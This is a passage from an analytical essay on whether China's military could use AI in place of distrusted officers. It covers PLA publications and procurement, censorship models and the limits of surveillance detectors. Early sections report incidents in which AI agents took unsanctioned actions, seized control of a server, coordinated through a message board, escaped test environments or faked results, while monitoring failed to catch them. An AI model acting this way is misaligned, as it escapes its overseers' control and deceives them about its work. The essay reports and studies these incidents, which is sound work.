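AISI responded well, stopping its agents within about an hour of the alarm. Hugging Face locked out the attackers on 13 July, six days before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. PBS reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed them either.

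Better alarms would not have been enough at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June an alarm went off, and the staff on duty traced it to the agents and their message board but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July others found that agents had taken control of the server. They shut it down, fixed the weakness and let testing resume two days later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not appreciate the message board's importance at the time.

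The junior staff had no obvious motive to hide what they knew from their superiors, but in an army they would. A duty officer who halts the chairman's favourite program because of a strange message on a server risks his career if the message turns out to be harmless.

Some uses can tolerate a delay of days. If a program that orders spare parts oversteps its authority on Monday and a clerk finds out on Thursday, the army ends up with parts it doesn't need. If the agents control weapons, the delay has to be shorter than the time they need to do serious damage. The fastest response in the table took about an hour from the alarm, but nobody had noticed anything for three days before that.

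### Counting failures

These incidents do not give a reliable failure rate. Anthropic found trouble in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, according to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. AISI found trouble in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, even though both sets of tests included Mythos 5.

The two organisations counted different things. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to try. AISI gave its agents an open connection and a hard task, and gave some of them faulty instructions. Within AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44. An army could therefore get very different rates by choosing which models and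 conditions to count.

Nobody knows how often agents fail in ordinary use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping from test environments or faking results. But there is no count of the tasks agents completed without incident in the same period, or of the incidents nobody discovered. Companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents and how much they publish. Anthropic appears in this section partly because it searched its past records, and a company that had never done so would seem safer.

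These cases also do not show whether people would have done better. People shoot down friendly aircraft too. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq flew close to a pair of US Army helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A human hacker who is told that a real network is a simulation may well attack it. People given impossible targets by superiors they feared have falsified harvest figures, body counts and, by the PLA's own account, training results.

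A fair comparison would give officers and machines the same post for the same length of time, with the same gaps in their orders, and record what each did. Patriot comes closest, but the crew and the system worked together, so the inquiries could establish only that the crew trusted the system too much, not what a crew without it would have done. No such record exists for a brigade commander's work. The PLA could create one in its exercises, but it would need officers willing to report honestly on how well the machine had done their job.

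## What the Chinese military writes and buys

The PLA publishes a great deal about AI in its newspaper, its universities' journals and its invitations to bid for contracts. These sources show what the army is willing to say about machines taking over from officers and what it has tried to buy, but they are not a record of what Xi wants.

### The commander's last word

Lim searched more than 145,000 articles that the PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. He selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control, and sorted them by theme using combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as defending the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine.

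The newspaper ran 45 articles defending the commander in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share defending the commander rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Most of the increase from 45 to 153 occurred because the newspaper ran roughly three times as many articles linking AI to command.

The newspaper's consistent message is more informative than the rise. In 2018 one article called the human the "leading factor" in war, and in 2025 another argued that only a human commander can bear war's risks and responsibility. Articles published between those years describe AI as an assistant that sorts information and screens options. The newspaper took this position years before Xi removed most of his top commanders, so the position cannot have begun as a reaction to those purges.

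The argument from responsibility does not depend on how good the machines are, because even a program that beat every general in simulation could not be put on trial for losing a war.

Lim also found that these articles argue in terms of the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party leadership or political control. Lim warns against concluding that officers are defending their profession against the Party, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA, and operational language can serve a political purpose. A keyword count is also weak evidence of motive, because any article about command uses words like "commander" and "battlefield", and they would probably outnumber political terms whatever the writer's motive.

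### Why the newspaper might print this anyway

The PLA Daily belongs to the Central Military Commission and publishes nothing without authorisation. Lim therefore treats its position as an institutional commitment, which may differ from what officers privately believe. He also argues that if AI is replacing weakened commanders, someone is imposing this on the army against its stated view, which gives reason to doubt that the substitution will succeed.

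That inference is less secure than the counts, because the newspaper is not a reliable outlet for generals who oppose Xi. He chairs the commission that owns it, and in January 2026 it accused two of the PLA's most senior generals of undermining him.

The articles may simply repeat doctrine, which would explain why their message has changed so little. The Party's rule that it commands the gun rules out putting a machine in command, and editors take no risk by printing an approved formula.

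Professional interest could also explain these articles. Some of the newspaper's writers on AI serve in combat units or teach at military academies, and they have an obvious stake in concluding that experienced officers can't be replaced, though that conclusion may be correct.

Censorship further weakens this evidence. Officers who expect to lose their posts have less reason to stay loyal, so a leader who planned to replace them would want to keep the plan out of their newspaper. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that Xi has such a plan. If the newspaper would print these reassurances with a probability of 95% if he had no plan and 90% if he had one, reading them should lower the observer's estimate only to about 19%.

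The counts are better evidence of how officers might respond to a command system than of whether Xi wants one. If the PLA introduced such a system next year, its officers would have spent most of a decade reading that responsibility cannot be handed to a machine. That would give a reluctant commander a respectable reason to ignore the system's advice.

PLA theorists have sometimes gone further than the newspaper's usual formula. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, described a debate in which writers expected AI to command and make decisions together with human officers, each making up for the other's weaknesses. This is some evidence that the PLA has considered shared command, though human officers would still keep a role in it.

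### Nine thousand requests

Procurement notices are less exposed to the problem of official reassurance, because the PLA has to tell companies what it wants them to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), are the ones who warned in Foreign Affairs that the PLA might lean on AI to make up for weak officers. They found the requests with keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

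The PLA requested several decision-support systems. One would sort certain types of event by time, place and circumstances, then predict their direction. Another would help operational commanders plan responses to major events at home and abroad. A third would match intelligence from several sources by the location of the target. The PLA also asked for a way to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles, and for many tools to find and track ships and submarines.

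Systems like these would change what a commander knows and how many machines he can direct, but they are still designed for a commander to use. The system that could control 80 aircraft might let the PLA manage with fewer officers. It would also give each remaining officer command of more force, which a leader afraid of coups might not welcome.

Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether the projects produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted. They did not count requests by task, because many were too vague to categorize, and they had no access to classified requests. They withheld references to the individual documents, which are no longer online, so readers have to trust their selection.

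In March 2026 the American research organisation RAND published *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues. They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many more about AI in education and simulated training. In PLA publications, they found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines. Secrecy could explain part of the difference, since an army has more reason to hide a command system than supply software.

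The requests reveal little about motive. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as compensation for weaknesses in its officer corps, and may want them because it does not trust its officers' skill in making decisions. The distrust they describe is of officers' skill, not their loyalty, and it does not appear as a reason in any of the requests they quote. The United States, Israel and Ukraine have also built such systems, and a wish to plan faster than the enemy is enough to explain the purchases.

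A request written for a leader who feared his generals might ask for a way to send orders from the chairman's office to weapons, bypassing the theatre command, or for controls that lock out a commander who departs from the plan. Probasco and colleagues quote no such request. The PLA would probably classify one, so its absence from public notices is weak evidence that nobody has made it.

### Software that watches people

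Some requests do suggest distrust of officers, but they seem aimed at watching officers more closely rather than replacing them. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their posts on popular Chinese apps. Another was for equipment to recover deleted information from phones and check payment records for signs of gambling. A third was for a tool to score "personnel" by how many dangerous websites they had registered on and how dangerous those sites were.

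Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers, civilians or others. They think some of the tools may be for monitoring the PLA's own people to guard against insider threats. If so, this is a much more practical response to distrust than replacing commanders with machines. Monitoring does not require a machine that can judge a battle. It can look for signs such as large gambling debts, which make an officer a plausible target for a bribe.

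Xi could not use it to learn whose side a general would take in a succession struggle. A careful plotter would avoid gambling sites and would not discuss the plot on his phone. An official who could secretly change the scores would also have power over careers, much as Miao Hua once did.

### What Chinese specialists distrust in AI

Chinese writers on military AI are often enthusiastic about its future but fairly pessimistic about its current state. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated writers wrote 20 of these, and defence industry engineers or researchers wrote another 16.

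The writers Bresnick cites worried that commanders would not trust recommendations that nobody could explain, and that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict. They expected systems trained on too little data to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and feared that an enemy could deceive them with doctored inputs. Although most thought AI and related technologies could make relations between great powers less stable, the writers generally favoured building the systems.

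Their complaints about data were more specific to China. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that staff seldom digitised some military records kept on paper. Others complained that data was hard to share between services. The PLA's exercises also lacked the scale and intensity of combat, so a weapon trained on data from them might behave differently in battle.

These articles predate the recent advances in language models, and their descriptions of AI as unable to handle abstract concepts are now outdated. Their complaints about data are less outdated, because a more capable model does not give the PLA records of a war it has not fought.

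Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, and found the same shortage of data. PLA researchers proposed collecting more data, generating artificial examples and designing models that need less data. Newer worries included hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the sources and explanations that his software selects. Some writers feared that AI would make errors so unlike human ones that officers would overlook them. Others wrote about backdoors, and a group at an army research institute devised a way to assess how vulnerable different PLA systems are. By June 2026 the PLA Daily was also warning about sycophancy.

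The PLA also openly criticizes its officers, using the stock phrase "five incapables" for those who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle the unexpected. Defenders of substituting AI for officers could cite the phrase as a good summary of the problem they want to solve.

But the remedies in the articles that Wang and colleagues read would mostly train or help officers rather than replace them. The articles propose courses in AI, libraries of practice cases, and temporary postings to civilian projects where officers can gain experience working with machines. They also suggest presenting a system's options so that a commander can choose among them more easily. Wang and colleagues list the use of advanced AI to make up for commanders' shortcomings as a possibility to watch for.

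Both reviews depend on what Chinese authors are willing and able to publish. Bresnick warns that writers may censor themselves and that even authors inside the PLA may not know about its latest systems. Wang and colleagues could read only abstracts or summaries for some journals. An article about a fault is still useful evidence that somebody in the field has thought of it, but it does not show that the officials who buy the systems have read the article.

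### Control by which human?

Wang and colleagues found little discussion in PLA publications of AI acting outside human control. They also found no article or report devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", although Chinese civilian regulators penalise AI-generated content that defames the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may assume that any system it develops or uses will be politically reliable, and call for research into whether that assumption holds.

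This gap is surprising if the PLA is preparing to trust machines in place of officers. The Party devotes an entire career track, the political commissars, to the reliability of its soldiers, so one would expect somebody to be writing about how to test the allegiance of machines that were about to take over the soldiers' work. The work may be secret, or the PLA may regard it as a job for civilian researchers. Wang and colleagues cannot tell why military authors do not write about such subjects.

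The two reviews drew on different journals, so comparing them does not show that the PLA has stopped worrying about control since the articles in Bresnick's sample. Several journals in the later review publish engineering research, whose authors have little reason to discuss escalation or runaway machines.

Chinese civilian experts do discuss loss of control. In September 2025 the country's most influential AI standards body released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out how technical experts and policy advisers see the risks of AI and what to do about them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in the framework about losing control of AI and about abuse of open-source models. The framework makes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, from development to use, according to SESEC's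 summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

The new version adds a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, according to China Daily (2025). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said on the internet regulator's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

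The Framework is good evidence that people who advise the Chinese government take loss of control seriously. It is not a military regulation, and it does not show what the PLA does with its own systems. A commitment to human control also does not specify who should have that control, which is what a ruler afraid of coups cares about most, because a drone fleet in the hands of a rebellious general is under human control.

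### How fear gets into the data

Lim's second argument is about what a machine would learn from an army in the middle of a purge. Others had anticipated parts of it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes subordinates who filter intelligence to suit the leadership, and other analysts had predicted that the purges would inflate reports of readiness. These accounts stop at the misinformed leader, while Lim argues that the software would also learn from the false reports.

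An officer who has watched his superiors disappear may think it dangerous to report that his unit is not ready, so he reports that it is. Engineers may use his report, along with thousands of others, to build a system that advises on which units to send where, or staff officers may feed such reports into an existing system. Either way, the system treats the false report as fact. Its recommendation shows the leader no sign of the officer's fear, and he may trust it more than he would have trusted the officer.

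For example, suppose that 60 of 100 battalions are ready for war and 40 are not. Before a purge, half the commanders of unready battalions lie, so the database shows 80 ready. After the purge, nine in ten of those commanders lie, and it shows 96. A planner who needs 24 ready battalions asks the software how many to send. It recommends 25, but on average only 15 of them are ready.

The usual test of a trained system, which checks its predictions against data held back from training, would not catch this. A program that always predicted "ready" would agree with 96% of the held-back reports, although only 60% of the battalions were ready. If the leader asked the software which of his policies had improved readiness most, it might well name the purge, after which the reported figure rose by 16 points.

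Lim notes that in its late 2025 disciplinary rules against falsified readiness, the commission also warns against incomplete implementation of the chairman responsibility system. An officer must therefore report truthfully and show that he has carried out the chairman's instructions in full. He can't do both if he was instructed to be ready by a certain date and the spare parts haven't arrived.

Lim then looked for this problem in the PLA Daily. About 340 articles linked AI to training data or its quality. The annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some are quite sophisticated. One warns that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. The newspaper also used the Chinese term for data fabrication six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear 50 to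 70 times a year.

He found no article saying that officers afraid of a purge might corrupt the data for military AI. He tried several combinations of search terms, which turned up articles about fraud in civilian statistics, enemy manipulation and technical flaws in data sets.

Lim does not claim to know the reason for the silence. Military specialists may not have noticed the connection, or they may have noticed it but be unable to print it, because they would have to name the chairman's own campaign as a cause of the lying. The second explanation seems more likely, given how much the newspaper prints about each subject separately. Lim argues that the silence would be damaging even then, because an army that cannot discuss a fault in its own press cannot debate a remedy there or train its officers to watch for it. This is true of open debate, but engineers could still discuss the problem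 in classified reports, or fix it under a politically harmless name such as "data quality".

### How much of the data depends on officers

Lim says his argument applies to systems that rely on human reports, such as software that plans operations from records of readiness, supplies and personnel. It applies much less to systems that learn mainly from sensors, including those for targeting, image recognition and tracking submarines. For example, an operator's fear of his commander does not change a sonar recording of a submarine. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues collected were for tools that learn mainly from sensors, so the argument has little bearing on a large part of the PLA's AI programme.

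Sensor data still depends on people. A camera can faithfully record an exercise that the commander rehearsed for weeks, and a model trained on the recording will learn how a battalion performs when it knows what is coming. Someone also has to label much of the data. If an officer labels a missed shot as a hit, the model will be trained on a false result even though the image is genuine.

A leader could also estimate how many readiness reports are false by sending inspectors without notice to 50 battalions chosen at random. In the example, they should find about 30 ready. Allowing for chance, the true share would almost certainly be between 45% and 75%, far below the reported 96%. Engineers could then correct the system's overall estimates, but they still would not know which of the uninspected battalions were unready. The inspectors would also have to be willing to report bad news.

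Lim's argument also assumes that purges make officers lie more, and he has no measure of how many reports are false. A campaign that punished only the liars and left honest commanders of weak units alone could make reports more accurate. The sharp rise in articles about data fabrication in 2026 could mean that officers were falsifying more, or that the commission was trying harder to stop them.

He makes a narrower point that is persuasive. The systems that would be most useful for replacing a distrusted commander also depend most on what commanders report. A leader can have an excellent submarine detector without honest officers, but a program that decides which brigades to commit to a landing needs accurate information about which brigades can fight. For now, most of that information comes from the commanders the program is supposed to replace.

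### The people who sell the machines

Weapons makers and the officials who buy from them also have something to hide, and Xi has had reason to distrust them. Li Shangfu, the defence minister he removed in 2023, had previously run the Equipment Development Department, which oversees the PLA's weapons purchases. In July 2023 the department publicly asked for information about procurement corruption going back to October 2017. When the Party expelled Li in June 2024, it accused him, according to Xinhua, of taking and paying bribes and corrupting the equipment sector. In December 2023 China's top political advisory body also removed three senior executives of state-owned missile and arms companies without public explanation.

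None of these cases is known to involve faulty AI, but they involve the same offices and some of the same industry that would supply it, and AI gives a dishonest supplier new opportunities. An inspector can check a shell by weighing or firing it. But if a company trains a targeting model on the pictures that the army will use to test it, the model will pass, and the inspector may discover the fraud only when the model misidentifies an unfamiliar ship. An official who has taken the company's money also has an incentive to choose an easy test.

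The PLA is turning to commercial companies, which may help. Probasco and colleagues think it publishes such detailed requests partly to reach firms outside the traditional defence industry, which has struggled to develop the necessary technology. New suppliers bring competition and have fewer old friendships with procurement officers. But many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which keeps out some newcomers. An official also still writes the specification and signs for the result.

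The requests include advanced chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD. A leader who bought machines because he could not trust his own generals would be relying on parts designed in the United States, the country he expects his military to fight.

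## Studies of AI built under censorship and repression

The Chinese government keeps most of its military AI secret, but it has spent years making civilian AI serve the Party, and outsiders can test some of the results. The relevant systems are software that finds dissent among the public and chatbots that are required to avoid expressing dissent.

Some scholars expected AI of this kind to serve autocrats well. Feldstein, a political scientist who studies digital repression, wrote that AI "helps solve principal-agent loyalty problems" for autocrats. A ruler who watches a city with cameras and software needs fewer secret policemen, so fewer people can look away or change sides.

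### What frightened citizens leave out

Censorship software learns from examples of what people write and what censors remove. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang argues that repression makes these examples less informative about real opinion, because people who fear punishment stop writing what they think or disguise it. The software then performs worse. Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, originally called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and now calls it the authoritarian data problem.

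Self-censorship is common. In a survey reported in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 Chinese social media users admitted to some of it. Their reasons included keeping their accounts and avoiding a police summons.

An earlier experiment had shown that censorship changes what software learns. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. One set was trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and the other on Chinese-language Wikipedia, an uncensored site that China regularly blocks. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom and collective action, and any program built on them could inherit the difference.

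Yang studied censorship software using 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score political sensitivity. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes the experiment. According to Yang's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the software became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased. The loss was larger during crises, when people reveal what they had been hiding. The abstract gives no percentages for these effects.

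Yang then tried to fix the problem with more data. Farrell reports that adding more posts from the censored service barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese-language Twitter users improved it significantly.

The source of the data could matter more than the amount, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software catches 95% of hostile posts that use familiar language and 30% of the rest. In a quiet month, 90% of hostile posts use familiar language, so it catches about 89% overall. In a crisis, people write things they have never dared to write before, so only 40% of hostile posts use familiar language and it catches 56% overall. Doubling the supply of quiet-month posts might raise the 95% to 96%, which would barely change the crisis figure. Foreign posts that raised the 30% to 60% would bring the crisis figure up to 74%.

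How much foreign data can help is disputed. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that the benefit is limited because the coded language people use on Weibo may not resemble posts on Western platforms. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and has reason to hope this is true. But his view is compatible with Yang's result, since foreign posts could improve the software considerably and still leave it worse than honest domestic posts would. Law also advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving the censors examples of coded speech.

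Yang wrote in 2024 that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem, but that may now be too pessimistic. Current language models are trained on so much text that they can often infer what a new pun means from the sentence around it, which a classifier trained only on past deletions could not do. However, a pun's meaning does not show how many people privately agree with it.

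A ruler who wanted software to judge his officers would find it harder to get useful data than the censors do. Censors can draw on what Chinese speakers abroad write freely, but no large group of serving PLA officers discusses Xi on an open platform. A model could learn about combat from foreign armies' records, but not which brigade commander in Fujian has lost faith in Xi or, given the false reporting inside the PLA, which one has overstated his brigade's readiness.

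### Ninety disloyal officers and 999 loyal ones

Even with honest data, someone has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the state acts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a grievance.

The dilemma is severe when opponents are rare. In an army of 100,000 officers, of whom 100 are disloyal, a detector that catches 90% of the disloyal and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 disloyal officers and 999 loyal ones, so only about one flagged officer in twelve would be disloyal. The table shows what happens when the ruler moves this detector's threshold, assuming that suspicion scores follow bell curves of the same width for loyal and disloyal officers.

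| Threshold | Disloyal officers flagged | Disloyal officers missed | Loyal officers flagged | Share of flagged officers who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| As above | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |
| Very high | 46 | 54 | 10 | 82% |

At the lowest threshold, a ruler who removed everyone flagged would lose a tenth of his officer corps. At the highest, he would remove few loyal officers, but more than half of the disloyal ones would keep their posts with a clean result on their files.

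False alarms can also make rebellion more attractive to loyal officers who have not been flagged yet. The officer in the earlier inequality rebels if his chance of success exceeds 47%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the detector will have him arrested whatever he does, that threshold falls to 42%. A 1% chance makes hardly any difference, at least if the ruler runs the detector only once.

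Before arresting anyone, the ruler could give all 1,089 officers flagged by the detector a second test with the same error rates. That would leave 81 disloyal officers and only ten loyal ones, provided the two tests err independently. If both draw on bank and phone records, a loyal colonel with gambling debts may fail both.

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true of a detector with a fixed error rate, but not of one that improves. If the false alarm rate fell to one in 100,000, the detector would flag about one loyal officer. They also give stronger reasons to doubt such an improvement. People learn what the software looks for and stop doing it, and officials adjust the numbers they feed into it. Local officials may also suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance.

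A detector of disloyal officers would also need past examples to learn from, and the obvious ones are the men Xi has purged. Some of them may have been plotting, while others may only have been corrupt or on the losing side of a dispute. Software trained on these cases would learn to recognise the sort of officer who gets purged, and so would reproduce suspicions Xi already had.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI can still strengthen an autocratic regime by identifying known people in controlled settings, filtering content with predictable signs and sorting leads for human investigators. A security service that already suspects a general could therefore use AI to follow him, which is much easier than picking him out of 100,000 people.

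Their main illustration is the health code system China used during the pandemic. Each person's phone showed a green, yellow or red code, which could restrict travel or even leaving home. People received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. After protests in November 2022, Beijing abruptly dropped most restrictions but still detained some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The example is a loose test of their argument, because the codes were meant to track infection, not disloyalty, and economic strain also pushed Beijing to change course.

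One episode from the same system better illustrates a ruler's problem with his agents. In Henan in 2022, customers of several rural banks wanted to travel to protest about their deposits, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. The software followed the instructions of people who had access to it and were protecting themselves from a scandal. Their actions left the central government with a health code system that the public had reason to distrust.

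### Pass marks for a chatbot

With chatbots, the Party is instead trying to control what the machine itself produces. The current rules are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for AI services offered to the public that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. The first is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and others include harming the national image, discrimination and breach of privacy. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

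| What testers check | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 4,000 items of each type of training data, checked by hand | 96% acceptable |
| At least 10% of each type of training data, checked by software | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| At least 300 questions that the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions that it should answer | At most 5% refused |

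The main text requires the 90% mark, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods for testers. Under the last row, a firm can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer cover the country's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects.

To meet these marks, firms first reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", then filter the rest with keywords, software and spot checks. They can then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples that people have labelled for safety. A reviewer must approve every label. Once the service is running, firms screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. Apps that run the model on a phone must also check its answers against a keyword list.

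The 90% applies to the model's output before any filtering. If a filter then stopped nine in ten of the bad answers, only 1% of answers to the test questions would break the rules. This calculation assumes that the filter works as well on the questions the model gets wrong as on any others. If engineers build the model and the filter from the same list of forbidden topics, a topic missing from the list is likely to get past both.

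The standard seems to account for this. Its reference methods call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, and for new test questions at least monthly. Firms also need staff who keep up with national policy. So the method depends on people continually updating the software to reflect what has become sensitive.

Law describes a case from September 2025, when a live microphone at a military parade picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Talk of "150 years old" spread on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user found that a joke about immortality he had sent to a colleague never arrived. A model trained that summer had no basis for treating the number 150 as political, but the controls worked well once somebody had decided what to block.

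According to CSET (2025), it is unclear how closely firms will follow rules like this standard while they are racing to release new models.

### What the models refuse

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download and run. They changed one political feature of a request at a time and kept the rest the same, rather than only counting refusals. In one experiment they set the same activity in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. In another they varied whether the request would help people act together and whether it favoured or opposed the government.

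The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request when it concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether the request could help people act together than on whether it supported or opposed the government, so they often refused to help organise even a peaceful pro-government rally. Scholars have found a similar pattern among human censors in China, who tolerate a fair amount of criticism but reliably remove posts that could lead people to act together.

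This is evidence that a state can put its priorities into a machine. The Chinese developers produced models that distinguish between political requests in much the way the Party's censors do. Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether training, data or filters caused this pattern, or how much of it was due to regulation.

The models applied those priorities less well. They refused some mild criticism that would not have helped anyone organise, although they could tell criticism from coordination. When prompted in Chinese, they more often deflected the question instead of openly refusing. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers have an incentive to make models refuse too much, because leaving forbidden content available risks breaking the rules. Many officers in a purge would have a similar incentive to be overcautious.

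Compliance also differs greatly between Chinese models. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested QwQ-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba. QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 of 10,030 prompts designed to study censorship, mostly about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989. It may have complied with censorship on other prompts by repeating the official line instead of refusing. The test also predates the current standard, which covers services to the public. A model that a firm releases for others to run may answer more freely than the same model in a Chinese app with added filters.

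These studies and the standard support only the conclusion that a government can get a model to behave acceptably in a high percentage of cases on listed subjects. A firm can keep training its model until it reaches the pass marks, which invites specification gaming, and the pass marks don't measure how the model would handle a subject that no tester had thought of. An army could write 2,000 questions about coups and get the answers it wanted on 98% of them without learning what the model would do in a situation the questions didn't cover, such as receiving contradictory orders from two members of the Central Military Commission.

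### Good enough for the Party

The Party may not need anything better from its chatbots. Margaret Roberts, who worked with Yang on the encyclopedia study, has argued that censorship can work through friction, by making information hard enough to get that most people give up, even though a determined person could still find it.

On this view, a filter can succeed even if it has many holes. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about a forbidden subject and it refuses 95% of them. If one in twenty of those refused finds a way round, fewer than 1,000 people get an answer. The other roughly 9,000 give up. The Party can tolerate 1,000 well-informed people, especially if they do not know about one another.

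Information control may also make AI models favour the Party without anyone designing them to do so. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that found signs of Chinese state-coordinated media in the training data of American models. Versions of Claude and GPT could reproduce distinctive phrases from that media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. Good Authority also reports that a country's restrictions on its press affect how models answer questions about its politics in the local language. Repression removes information from the data, as Yang argues, but the data that remains can still favour the repressive government.

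An authoritarian state may even have better data for some tasks, such as facial recognition, because people can hide their opinions much more easily than their faces. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research by the economist David Yang, which found that such states may have an advantage in facial-recognition innovation.

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) think that parts of China's surveillance work as intended. Cameras and tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, and in Xinjiang the state combines biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores to control the Uyghur population. Yet recorded incidents of public dissent in China have continued to rise. Both findings can be true, because nobody knows how many protests there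 would have been without the cameras.

China's success also relies on many people. Carrozza and colleagues mention neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police, who were watching the population long before the software arrived. Law reports that AI does the first scan of online content but human reviewers still make the final judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases. A ruler could reasonably call this arrangement a success, but after years of automation it still depends on loyal people working alongside the machines.

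### From chatbots to weapons

Results from chatbots and censorship apply only partly to military systems. The problem Yang found and the one Lim described both matter much less for systems that learn from sensors. A military model also has fewer users, and its owners know who they are. The owners can keep it on a closed network and give it a much narrower job than answering the public's questions.

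Censors and the PLA also face different opponents. A censor faces hundreds of millions of people with time to invent puns, but most of them have no technical resources, and their attempts give him new examples every day. If he misses a joke, he can add it to the blocklist within days. The PLA would face a foreign military that can jam its sensors, feed it false signals and hold back its best techniques until a war starts. The PLA would have few examples to learn from beforehand and little time to update its systems afterwards.

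Censored chatbots and military AI differ most in how much harm a single error can do. A chatbot that answers one forbidden question in twenty will embarrass its maker and may prompt a visit from the regulator. An air defence battery that ignores one order in twenty to hold its fire could shoot down an airliner or the ruler's own plane. Friction, which reduces lapses without preventing all of them, is good enough when each lapse does little harm, but not when a ruler needs one particular order obeyed.

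The political controls used on civilian models might also make a military model worse at its job. A staff officer who asks for ten reasons why a landing on Taiwan could fail needs all ten, including any weaknesses in a plan that Xi has approved. A model with the habits that Liu and colleagues found might treat the request as criticism and deflect it. The PLA could avoid this by training its own model without those restrictions, but someone would have to authorise a model that can criticise Xi's plans to his officers.
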